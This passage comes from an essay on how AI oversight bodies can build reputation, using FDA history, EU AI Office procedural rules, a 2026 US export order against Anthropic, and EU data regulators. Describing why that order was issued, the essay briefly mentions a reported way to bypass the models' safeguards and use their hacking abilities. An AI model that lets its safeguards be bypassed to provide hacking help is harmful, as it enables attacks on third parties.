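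The FDA publicly cites supportive votes from its advisory committees to strengthen its credibility, so a committee's reputation can add to the agency's own. This benefit depends on how the agency treats the committee's advice, as the FDA found when it approved an Alzheimer's drug against a near-unanimous vote. An AI oversight body that wants the same benefit should decide in advance which kinds of case go to a committee, publish the questions it asks, and respond in writing whenever it disagrees with the committee.

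The AI Office could use its Scientific Panel in this way, but the July rules let the Commission appoint panel members directly to evaluate models. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology firms, objects in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that this raises doubts about impartiality. The objection is reasonable if the same experts evaluate a model and then advise on what to do about it. The Office could avoid the problem by keeping anyone who tested a model out of the panel's discussion of that case.

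### The withdrawal of Avastin's breast cancer approval

The FDA's decision on Avastin, a cancer drug made by Genentech, involved almost every part of a fair procedure. In February 2008 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, on condition that it confirms the benefit in further trials. In the first trial, adding Avastin to chemotherapy kept women's cancer from getting worse for about five and a half months longer, but did not significantly extend their lives.

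In Genentech's later trials, the drug delayed the disease by much less and again did not significantly extend survival. It could also cause severe side effects, including bleeding and holes in the gut. In July 2010 an advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer approval, and in December the FDA's drug centre proposed the same. Genentech exercised its right to a hearing.

At the hearing in June 2011, the drug centre and Genentech argued as opposing parties, and an official from a different part of the agency presided. Patients also spoke, many of them convinced that Avastin was keeping them alive. The advisers voted 6 to 0 for the drug centre's position on each question. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the breast cancer approval that November and published her reasons. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for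 breast cancer.

Carpenter, Aaron Kesselheim and Steven Joffe had urged the FDA to do this in a New England Journal of Medicine essay, *Reputation and Precedent in the Bevacizumab Decision* (bevacizumab is Avastin's generic name). According to the summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Daniel Carpenter*, they based their argument on the importance of procedural and scientific consistency. The FDA had approved the drug early because Genentech would test it further. If the agency had kept the approval after the drug failed those tests, other companies with accelerated approvals would have had less reason to take their own trials seriously. The FDA might then have become more reluctant to approve drugs early.

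The ruling stuck, and Genentech did not challenge it in court. The hearing probably deserves little of the credit, because Genentech's own trials had gone against it, two committees had voted against it by wide margins, and the company could go on selling the drug. The hearing mattered more for onlookers, because patients and politicians who hated the result could see that Genentech had presented its best case to someone other than the officials who wanted the approval removed.

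An AI oversight body will face similar choices when it attaches conditions to its decisions. Suppose it lets a developer release a model provided the developer completes another safety test within three months. If the test goes badly and the body does nothing because the model has become popular, other developers will treat its conditions as a formality.

### The rules for AI Office cases

The Commission has written two sets of procedural rules for the AI Office. The first covers providers of general-purpose models. The Commission published a draft in March 2026, took comments and adopted the rules in July. The second, a draft of 12 October, covers AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The Commission planned to adopt the second set by the end of the year, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year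 fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

Under the July rules, the European Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer in writing and can ask for an extension. Its answer may not exceed 50 pages, though supporting evidence can go in annexes. The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers. They may not pass on what they read.

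This protects companies that have given the Commission their secrets. It also makes the defence harder, because the provider's own engineers, who usually know the model best, cannot read the unredacted file. The October draft similarly restricts access to outside advisers.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Any investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, plus any time the case spends in court. CCIA Europe wanted such steps to pause the clock instead. After ten years, few of the people who built a model may still work for the provider, but a short limit would reward a company for dragging out an investigation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from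 AI, supported the limits, which it considers consistent with EU competition law.

The software industry's trade group, BSA (2026), also sent comments. The table compares the March draft with some of the responses and with what the Commission adopted.

| Issue | March draft | What critics wanted | July rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | Four weeks, or up to two months for complex cases (CCIA Europe) | At least 21 days |
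| Form of hearing | Written only | An oral hearing and an independent hearing officer (BSA) | Written only |
| Outside evaluators | No formal way for providers to object; no declarations of interest | A right to object (CCIA Europe); public declarations (Uuk) | Providers can raise concerns; evaluators must declare interests |
| Switching off the provider's logs | Allowed | Remove the power (CCIA Europe and BSA) | Allowed only as far as the evaluation needs it |
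| Publishing evaluation results | No provision | Published summaries (Uuk) | No provision |

The Commission seems to have listened, although it may have planned some of these changes anyway. Both sides got something, which should help the rules look fair to more than one audience.

BSA's complaint about the hearing is the most serious of those the Commission did not accept. In the Commission's competition cases, parties have a right to request an oral hearing, and an independent officer oversees procedure. A dispute about an AI model may depend on whether the evaluators misunderstood an experiment, and engineers could often clear that up faster by answering questions than by exchanging 50-page documents. A hearing would add days to a case that is likely to take many months. It would also give providers a chance to be heard, the aspect of fairness that mattered in the nursing homes.

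The trade groups wrote mostly about fairness to the provider, while Uuk was more concerned with everyone else. A small firm that builds products on a provider's model may lose access or pay more if the provider learns that it complained, so Uuk wanted the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The July rules protect confidential information in general but do not mention complainants' identities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš again ask for better protection of people who supply information, this time in the October draft. Without that protection, the Office may have too little evidence to use its procedure, however fair it is.

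### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government was much less open in its dispute with Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before it could give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

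The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department often uses private letters of this kind to tell chip exporters they need a licence for particular customers. Reuters obtained the letter and reported on 15 June that Lutnick feared the models would help military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). The immediate trigger was a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

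The legal basis was disputable. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm notes that the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to cover it. Requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose, also had no precedent. An Anthropic customer sued to have the order struck down.

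Officials later gave more reasons. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the administration had lost trust in the company because of its behaviour, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was required.

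Even if Kessler was right that the procedure was lawful, the order did not look fair. Outsiders could not check the assessment or tell why the department had acted against only one company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attack on a company the administration disliked. The suspicion of an attack had some basis, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

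The order nevertheless worked. Anthropic obeyed at once and negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Reputation probably had little to do with Anthropic's compliance. The company said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Fear of legal penalties is a simpler explanation, since a wilful breach of US export controls can lead to prison. Negotiation was also a quick way to resolve the dispute, whereas a lawsuit might have lasted longer than the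 order did. Some managers may have privately thought the government had found a real problem, but there is no public evidence of this.

Fear also harmed the department in ways that did not show in those 18 days. Members of Congress from both parties questioned its preference for acting case by case over writing rules. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The administration has reportedly kept the scheme's final terms private. Developers may well cooperate, but a company that expects the next order to be arbitrary has less reason to volunteer information about its model's weaknesses. A judge who hears a challenge will also have no published reasoning to defer to.

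### Interim orders and a date for review

A defender of the Commerce Department could reply that careful procedure takes time an AI regulator doesn't have. The FDA made its final decision on Avastin 16 months after the first committee vote. In that time, a developer may replace its model several times, and criminals could use a dangerous model throughout.

The objection is right about emergencies, but most of the delay in a typical case has other causes. A 21-day reply period is short compared with the months the AI Office has already spent on its first cases. A body can also do much of the procedural work before any case begins, by publishing its tests, its thresholds and the form its decisions will take. If the Commerce Department had published its rules in May, it could have acted just as fast in June.

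In an emergency, a body can issue an interim order to stop the danger and hold the full hearing later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Each month on the market causes €300 million of harm if the model is flawed, and each month off the market wastes €20 million if it isn't. The expected monthly cost is €30 million for leaving the model on sale (10% of €300 million) and €18 million for suspending it (90% of €20 million), so the body should suspend it.

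If a month of testing lowers the chance of a flaw to 5%, leaving the model on sale would cost €15 million a month on average and suspending it would cost €19 million. The body should then lift the order, even though it was right to issue it. Without a fixed date for review, nobody has to redo the calculation, and officials who fear blame for a disaster have a reason to leave the order in place.

The July rules let the Commission issue interim orders before it opens a case but set no date for those orders to expire or be reviewed. They also don't require the Commission to hear the provider first. CCIA Europe wanted the power removed, or at least made conditional on a right to be heard and evidence of a direct and immediate risk. Uuk supports the power and wants the Commission to have it after a case opens as well. A fixed expiry date would address part of the industry's complaint and still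 let the Commission act quickly, but it would not address the argument that the Commission lacked the authority to create the power.

Review dates can lead to rushed decisions, as the FDA's deadlines may have done. A body that runs out of time might lift an order on the thirtieth day or renew it automatically. The provider gains by withholding information if the order expires by default, but the body has no reason to hurry if the order continues by default.

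In one workable design, the order would lapse after 30 days unless the body had heard the provider and published its reasons for renewing it. The 30-day period would pause while the provider failed to hand over information or access that the body had properly requested. Someone who did not work on the original order should decide on each renewal, which should require new evidence or an explanation of why the tests are still unfinished. The body could keep dangerous technical details out of its published reasons, as long as the provider and a court could see them.

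## Moral reputation: protecting the right people

Moral reputation covers two beliefs about an oversight body. One is that it cares about the people its decisions affect, and the other is that it has integrity, meaning that it is free from capture and its officials don't use their positions for private gain. Carpenter, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, asks whether the FDA shows "compassion to those affected by its decisions" and whether it is "captured or inappropriately influenced".

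An oversight body can be free of corruption and still treat people callously. Suppose a regulator finds a security flaw in a chatbot and makes the developer switch it off overnight. Thousands of blind people who rely on it to read their letters lose it without warning. Those users will not think well of the regulator, even though its officials have no ties to any AI company. A body can also be kind to the public but captured by the industry it oversees. Officials at another regulator might answer every worried parent personally and still never rule against the company they hope to work for next.

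### Patients against the FDA

The best-known moral attack on the FDA concerned its care for dying patients. In the mid-1980s AIDS usually killed people within two years of diagnosis, and the first drug against the virus, AZT, did not reach the market until 1987. Patients who joined a trial of a new drug might get a placebo, and those outside it might die before it ended. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access. In the 1970s cancer patients had fought the agency over its refusal to approve laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels, which later failed in a clinical trial.

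Economists had complained for years that new medicines reached Americans late. According to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks the patients' attack on the agency's moral reputation did far more to change its behaviour. Both groups objected to delay, but the economists could only estimate how many people it harmed, while the patients could go on television and say that the agency was killing them.

The FDA let more patients who had no alternative take experimental drugs outside trials. It also approved some drugs after fewer trials, or based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers hope will predict whether patients live longer. In 1991 it approved the AIDS drug ddI largely because the drug raised patients' counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys.

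These changes put the agency's technical reputation at risk, because early access can stop a trial from producing results. Suppose a trial needs 400 patients and 50 join each month, so recruitment takes eight months. If four-fifths of those patients can get the drug elsewhere without risking a placebo, only 10 will join each month and recruitment will take 40 months. Everyone who falls ill in the meantime has to choose a treatment without knowing whether it works. The FDA limited this problem by reserving much of its early access for people who could not join a trial.

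Surrogate endpoints can also mislead. In the European Concorde trial, researchers gave AZT to people who had HIV but no symptoms, some immediately and others later. Immediate treatment raised immune-cell counts but did not help people live longer. Some activists changed their minds about speeding up drug approval. According to Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996), the Treatment Action Group infuriated other activists in 1994 by asking the FDA to require a larger trial before approving saquinavir, a new AIDS drug.

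### Did the agency give way?

Carpenter argues that the FDA adapted to an angry audience while keeping its principles and its power, whereas many histories of the period conclude that activists forced it to change. Some of the timing supports Carpenter, because the agency proposed rules for wider access to experimental drugs in 1983, before people with AIDS had organized on any scale. It also kept deciding which drugs to approve and which further trials companies had to run in return. In 2011 it withdrew Avastin's breast cancer approval despite patients' protests.

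Other decisions also fit the view that the FDA gave way. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled its staff and approved Exondys, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, despite limited evidence that it helped. By then patient groups had become more professional, partly with drug companies' money, so officials who listened to these groups might also have been hearing the companies' views.

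The agency seems to have kept its power to refuse drugs for dying patients but become less willing to use it. This is not always bad. The reviewer in Asterisk points out that smaller trials make it possible to develop rare-disease drugs that would otherwise be too expensive to test.

An AI oversight body could copy the part of this response that required the least from the FDA. The regulator that switched off the chatbot could have let blind users keep a restricted version until they found a replacement, without changing its finding that the model was unsafe.

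### Fees from the companies under review

Suspicion that the FDA served drug companies grew after 1992, when it began charging them to review their drugs. The agency was short of money and under pressure to work faster, and the fees let it hire more drug reviewers. The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. Asterisk's reviewer credits the fees with faster drug reviews and more thorough factory inspections.

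A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency gains no money by approving it. The industry's influence is less direct. Congress must renew the fee law every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the companies. For the first ten years, the law also let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. That may have left it better equipped to approve Vioxx than to notice the harm afterwards.

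The evidence of capture is mixed. Carpenter links review deadlines to later safety problems, but that link is disputed, and it would show haste more than favouritism. Miller argues in Issues in Science and Technology that the agency became harder on the industry in the 20 years before 2010, as applications came to include more trials and patients and development costs rose steeply. A captured agency would probably not raise the industry's costs so much. But large companies can afford big trials better than their smaller rivals can, and may also run them for their own reasons.

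Fees would be riskier for an AI oversight body than for the FDA, because hundreds of companies pay the FDA, while only a few developers make the most advanced models. If five developers paid equal shares into a voluntary scheme and one left, the body would lose 20% of its budget. A testing institute that already depends on developers for access should be especially wary of relying on them for money too. A compulsory levy set by the legislature would be safer, provided the developers had no say in how the body spent it.

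### Checking the Irish figures

A publicly funded regulator can still be suspected of serving the companies it oversees. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the EU's privacy cases against them. The Irish state funds the commission, which keeps none of the fines it imposes. The campaign group Ekō still accuses it of acting "like Meta's assistant" in *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*.

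*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) repeats a common claim among critics that the Irish data protection authority "dismisses" 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. The figure comes from noyb's *Irish DPC "handles" 99,93% of GDPR complaints, without decision?* (2021). The authority had reported about 10,000 complaints in 2020 and planned six or seven formal decisions for 2021. Seven in 10,000 is 0.07%, which leaves 99.93%. The statistic is therefore a five-year-old forecast that compares one year's complaints with the decisions planned for the next.

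Newer figures partly support the critics. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the authority concluded 2,569 complaints that year and formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases, so "dismisses" is the wrong word. But it made only ten final decisions. Even if all ten came from complaints, they would equal 0.4% of the complaints it concluded. An earlier count by noyb (2023) found that 19,581 complaints had led to only eight formal decisions in five years.

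Most complaints end with advice or a settlement. This often makes sense, since 42% of complaints in 2025 were about people's requests to see their own data, and many of these arose from disputes with an employer or a company. Someone who just wants a copy of a file has little use for a formal decision. A settlement is less suitable for a complaint about how Meta uses everybody's data, because it may leave other users unprotected and gives the complainant no ruling to challenge.

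Other regulators' reactions are better evidence that the authority was lenient. A report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that other European regulators had overruled three-quarters of the authority's decisions in EU cases and demanded tougher action (The Irish Times, *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled*, 2023). Regulatory capture could explain this leniency, but caution about losing in court could explain it equally well. The authority has also issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, although other European regulators pushed some of them up. It collected only €125,000 in 2025, all from a public education body in Dublin, because a court must confirm each fine before the authority can collect it.

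### People who change sides

Niamh Sweeney became the Irish authority's third commissioner in October 2025. Sweeney had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, and noyb objected to the appointment. There is no public evidence that Sweeney has favoured Meta, but any mild ruling on the company will now look more suspicious.

Research on such moves has mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the US financial markets regulator for private law firms had, on average, been tougher enforcers, perhaps because winning hard cases advertised their skill. But the researchers also found signs of leniency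 among some of these lawyers.

The difference may come from what the next employer values. A law firm wants someone who knows how to win cases, whereas a company that applies for patents benefits directly from a generous examiner. An evaluator who hopes to join an AI developer could face either incentive. Finding a serious flaw in the developer's model would show talent, but recommending that the company withdraw the model might end the evaluator's chances there.

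An AI oversight body can't avoid hiring from the industry, because many of the people who understand advanced models work there. But it can make these hires sell their shares in AI companies and keep them off cases involving a former employer. It can also make departing staff wait before they join a company they have judged. A long unpaid wait would put off good applicants, so the body should pay departing staff for part of it.

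### Governments that court the companies they police

A government may want a company's investment while one of its departments judges the company's products. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the department that signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 to explore investment in British data centres and the use of AI in public services. Outsiders cannot be sure whether the institute's staff feel any pressure from this.

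Zenner and Koomen see the same conflict in the European Commission, which writes the EU's digital laws, enforces them and negotiates trade with the governments whose companies it polices. They say the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the United States was threatening tariffs. They also cite a report that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026. The technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, which shows how much companies want to influence the Commission but doesn't measure how often they succeed. The reported delay is more troubling because the competition department had already prepared the fine.

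Under the proposal, existing EU regulators would form a forum in 2027 to share evidence and methods. In the EU's next budget period, from 2028 to 2034, an existing agency that runs spending programmes would become a Digital Enforcement Agency. It could investigate and fine very large online services and providers of general-purpose AI models. One obstacle is the Meroni doctrine, a line of judgments by the Court of Justice that limits how much discretion EU institutions can hand to an agency. National governments may also defend their own regulators.

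The proposal would help the AI Office's moral reputation. If the Office drops its case against OpenAI and Anthropic during trade talks, many people will assume the Commission traded the case away, even if the real reason was weak evidence. An independent agency would be less open to that suspicion. It would still need governments to stand by its rulings when another country threatened to retaliate, and those governments might find it easier to abandon a small agency than the Commission.

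### Italy's data protection authority

Independence from ministers also does not stop officials from serving themselves. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was one of the first regulators to act against chatbots. It briefly banned ChatGPT in 2023, later fined OpenAI €15 million, and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025.

On 15 January 2026, Italian finance police searched the headquarters of Italy's privacy watchdog, the Garante della Privacy. Rome prosecutors were investigating its president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the three other board members over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption (Roberti and Jones, 2026, *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe*). According to Cimmarusti's *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*, the prosecutors suspect that the four claimed reimbursement for expenses unrelated to their work. They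 also suspect that the board let ITA Airways off with only a formal sanction and that its members accepted airline cards worth €6,000 each.

Stanzione told reporters he was "absolutely serene". Guido Scorza, another of the four, denied responsibility but resigned, writing that "the Garante needs credibility", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 18 giugno 2026* (2026) shows that the other three were still issuing decisions in June.

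In June an administrative court ordered the authority to let journalists see detailed records of its leaders' 2024 expenses but rejected their three other requests, according to Punto Informatico's *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy*. Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reports that Italy's Court of Auditors was contesting about €11,000 of the board's 2021 spending and that the criminal investigation was continuing. None of these steps is a finding that anyone took a bribe.

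The authority also lost its case against OpenAI. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The judgment did not result from the corruption investigation, though people who read only the headlines about both could easily think it did. Nobody has yet shown that the investigation has made companies less likely to obey the authority.

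Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) proposes a European ombudsman who would examine the finances and conduct of data protection authorities, but not their rulings. This division is sensible because it would give politicians no new way to influence a case. The article is less convincing when it cites a €44 million case against Meta, which the Italian authority reportedly lost through delay, as an example of "silent corruption". A missed deadline looks the same whether officials were bribed, careless or overworked. An AI oversight body could reduce such suspicions by publishing its leaders' detailed expenses and explaining the delay whenever a case runs out of time.

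### Whom should an AI body protect?

Even an oversight body with complete integrity has to decide whose interests come first. The Irish authority's strategy has five pillars "of equal priority", which include protecting individuals, prioritizing children and other vulnerable groups, and supporting organizations. Giving every pillar equal priority makes it hard to put children first, and it leaves unclear whose interests should prevail when a company's conflict with a user's.

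The Italian authority has acted for several groups. Garante Privacy (2026) lists work on deepfakes, workers' rights and age checks alongside its action against DeepSeek. Garante Privacy's *Geolocalizzazione dei lavoratori, il Garante sanziona Sicuritalia* reports that the authority fined the security company Sicuritalia more than €2 million over its tracking of workers' locations. The workers presumably welcomed the fine, but a security company's customers may want proof that the guards are where they should be.

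Technical evidence cannot settle such conflicts. Suppose a million adults and 50,000 children use a companion chatbot, designed for friendly or romantic conversation, and a regulator is considering a compulsory age check. The check would keep out 45,000 of the children (90%) but wrongly lock out 30,000 of the adults (3%). Better tests could make these numbers more accurate, but the regulator would still have to judge how bad it is for a child to use the chatbot and for an adult to lose it.

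The regulator will probably hear more from the adults. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their loss was far smaller than that of people with AIDS, but they too knew what they had lost and whom to blame. Children rarely organize, and people whom a criminal will harm with an AI model next year don't know it yet. If the regulator listens only to those who complain, it will tend to protect existing users at the expense of children and future victims.

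The regulator could appoint someone to argue for the absent groups in each major case, and state in its ruling who will lose and why it thinks the loss is justified. A statute that ranks the groups would make the ruling easier to defend, since the regulator could point to the legislature's choice instead of its own. The regulator should also reduce the losses where it can, for example by giving the 30,000 adults another way to prove their age.

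## Deference from courts and political superiors

Deferring to an oversight body means accepting its judgment because the body made it. Fear and agreement can produce the same behaviour without deference. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 export order while complaining that the process was unfair, which looks like fear of the penalties. A judge who studies the evidence on a model and finds it dangerous agrees with the regulator, but would have reached the same conclusion if a journalist had collected the evidence.

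A company that obeys only to avoid a fine will stop once the fine goes away, and a judge who agreed with one ruling may reject the next. Someone who defers to an oversight body will keep accepting its rulings, including close ones they can't assess themselves, until they lose confidence in it. Deference from courts and political superiors is especially valuable because they can cancel a ruling outright.

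### When politicians leave an agency alone

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) studied agencies that pursued their own policies even when politicians preferred others. Politicians leave such an agency alone if interfering would lose them benefits that the public credits to the agency, or if the agency's supporters can make interference politically damaging.

The US Post Office came to meet both. In the early 1890s Congress resisted paying for mail delivery to farms because the department was running a large deficit. Postal officials reduced the deficit, ran small experiments and won over farmers, businesses and the press. They then campaigned for savings banks in post offices, which appealed to European immigrants who distrusted private banks. Bankers' associations tried to restrict the scheme, but farmers' groups, welfare campaigners and journalists backed the department,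 and Congress passed it in 1910. In 1912 Congress also approved parcel post and gave the postmaster general unprecedented power to set prices.

The department could also refuse a president. It policed the mail for pornography and lotteries, and when Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried after 1905 to use this policing against their political opponents, postal officials refused.

The Interior Department had more formal power than almost any other agency. It distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, and a 1902 law gave it more than $100 million to irrigate dry land in the West. In Carpenter's account, it squandered the irrigation money, and about a decade later Congress put all those projects under outside review.

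Congress may not have been deferring to the Post Office. Rural delivery led many communities to close their local post office, and the number of offices fell by nearly a third in 20 years, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General (2023). Each closure left a politician with one fewer job to give a supporter. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald, as summarized by the history website Bunk, argue that members of Congress gave up this patronage because voters had come to prefer good services. If so, Congress agreed with the department rather than deferring to it. The refusal to help Roosevelt is better evidence of independence, because it went against the president's request.

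Few AI oversight bodies have public credit for their work or support from varied groups. A testing institute gets little credit for the attacks it prevents because the public can't see them. Varied support matters because a body that only AI companies defend will struggle to rule against them. An institute could widen its support by giving hospitals, banks and small firms something they would miss, such as prompt warnings about flaws in the models they use.

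### Chevron, Skidmore and Loper Bright

When a company challenges a U.S. federal agency in court, the judges may have to decide what the statute means and whether the agency acted reasonably under it. Three Supreme Court judgments set out how much weight the agency's interpretation of the statute should get.

In *Skidmore* (1944), the Supreme Court said that an agency's reading of a statute has only the "power to persuade". Judges give it more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept any reasonable agency reading of a silent or ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges must now find the single best reading themselves, although they may still give the agency's view the weight that *Skidmore* allows.

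Judges gave *Chevron* deference because a rule required it, whatever they thought of the agency, but agencies have to earn *Skidmore* deference. In theory, whether a ruling survives now depends more on the agency's care and consistency. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic could have had trouble under *Skidmore* because it was hard to reconcile with the department's earlier opinions on cloud software.

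In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026), Goodwin and Holm examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They counted a case as an agency win if the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the agency's rule for another reason.

| How the court reached its answer | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier judgment had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
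| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading and used *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

The *Skidmore* factors made no visible difference, but 15 cases are too few to rule out a useful effect. If the factors raised an agency's chance of winning each case to 70%, it would still win eight or fewer of 15 about one time in eight. Judges also disagree about how to use the factors. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that appeals courts already disagreed about how much weight to give agencies. In a few of Goodwin and Holm's cases, courts used the factors against an agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice.

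Agencies seem to be winning in court less often than before. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, studied 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 71% of the time overall and about 77% when the court applied *Chevron*. Goodwin and Holm, who work with a group that favours regulation, report a fall to 57%. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the other side of the argument, treats the same fall as a sign that *Loper Bright* is working as intended. However, the 57% figure comes from a different set of cases than Barnett and Walker's, and a Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* says that win rates have stayed "pretty consistent".

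A much longer record suggests that the deference rule matters less than lawyers think. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875, and found no consistent link between the rule in force and how often agencies won. Stiglitz argues that judges lack the time to redo most agencies' work, so they tend to defer under any rule, and that they can bend any rule to get the result they want in the few cases they care about. The finding doesn't prove that the rule has little effect, because agencies may adopt bolder readings of statutes when judges are more deferential, which would keep their win rate level even if the rule helped them.

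If win rates really have fallen by about 20 points, some companies will change their behaviour. The company in the invented example, which is deciding whether to withdraw an AI model, obeys only if it thinks the ruling has more than a 59% chance of surviving. It would obey at 77% and defy at 57%, unless defiance also cost it about €4 million in lost customers and staff. The 77% and 57% figures are win rates for disputes about statutes, so they give only a rough idea of any particular order's chances.

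So far, there is more evidence that a well-drafted statute earns an agency deference from courts than that careful work does. An AI regulator's best protection in an American court would be a law saying that the regulator may decide which risks are serious enough to act on. Careful work still matters because judges also review whether an agency's decision was reasonable, which *Loper Bright* did not change. If Stiglitz is right about judges' workload, a busy judge will also find it easier to uphold a clear, well-documented ruling.

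### Technical assessments in EU courts

EU judges decide for themselves what EU law means, so the AI Office can't expect deference on whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. They are more restrained about complex technical or economic assessments, where they ask whether the European Commission made a "manifest error" instead of deciding the matter afresh. The Court of Justice limited this restraint in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case that the Commission lost. It held that judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it can support the conclusion.

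Courts also scrutinize procedure. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission had refused to let a university import an electron microscope duty-free because a group of experts thought European microscopes were just as good. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had not had a hearing, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. A provider could raise all three complaints against an AI Office evaluation, so the testers' expertise could matter as much in court as their results.

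### Dismissal by the president

A superior who dislikes a ruling can sometimes replace the officials who made it. For decades Congress limited this risk by allowing presidents to dismiss the heads of certain agencies only for specific reasons. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court removed that protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

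President Trump fired two Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. It reasoned that because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the president must be free to dismiss the people who use it. Chief Justice John Roberts added that independent agencies are still subject to politics, because they often become more subservient to Congress, and that voters find it harder to know whom to blame.

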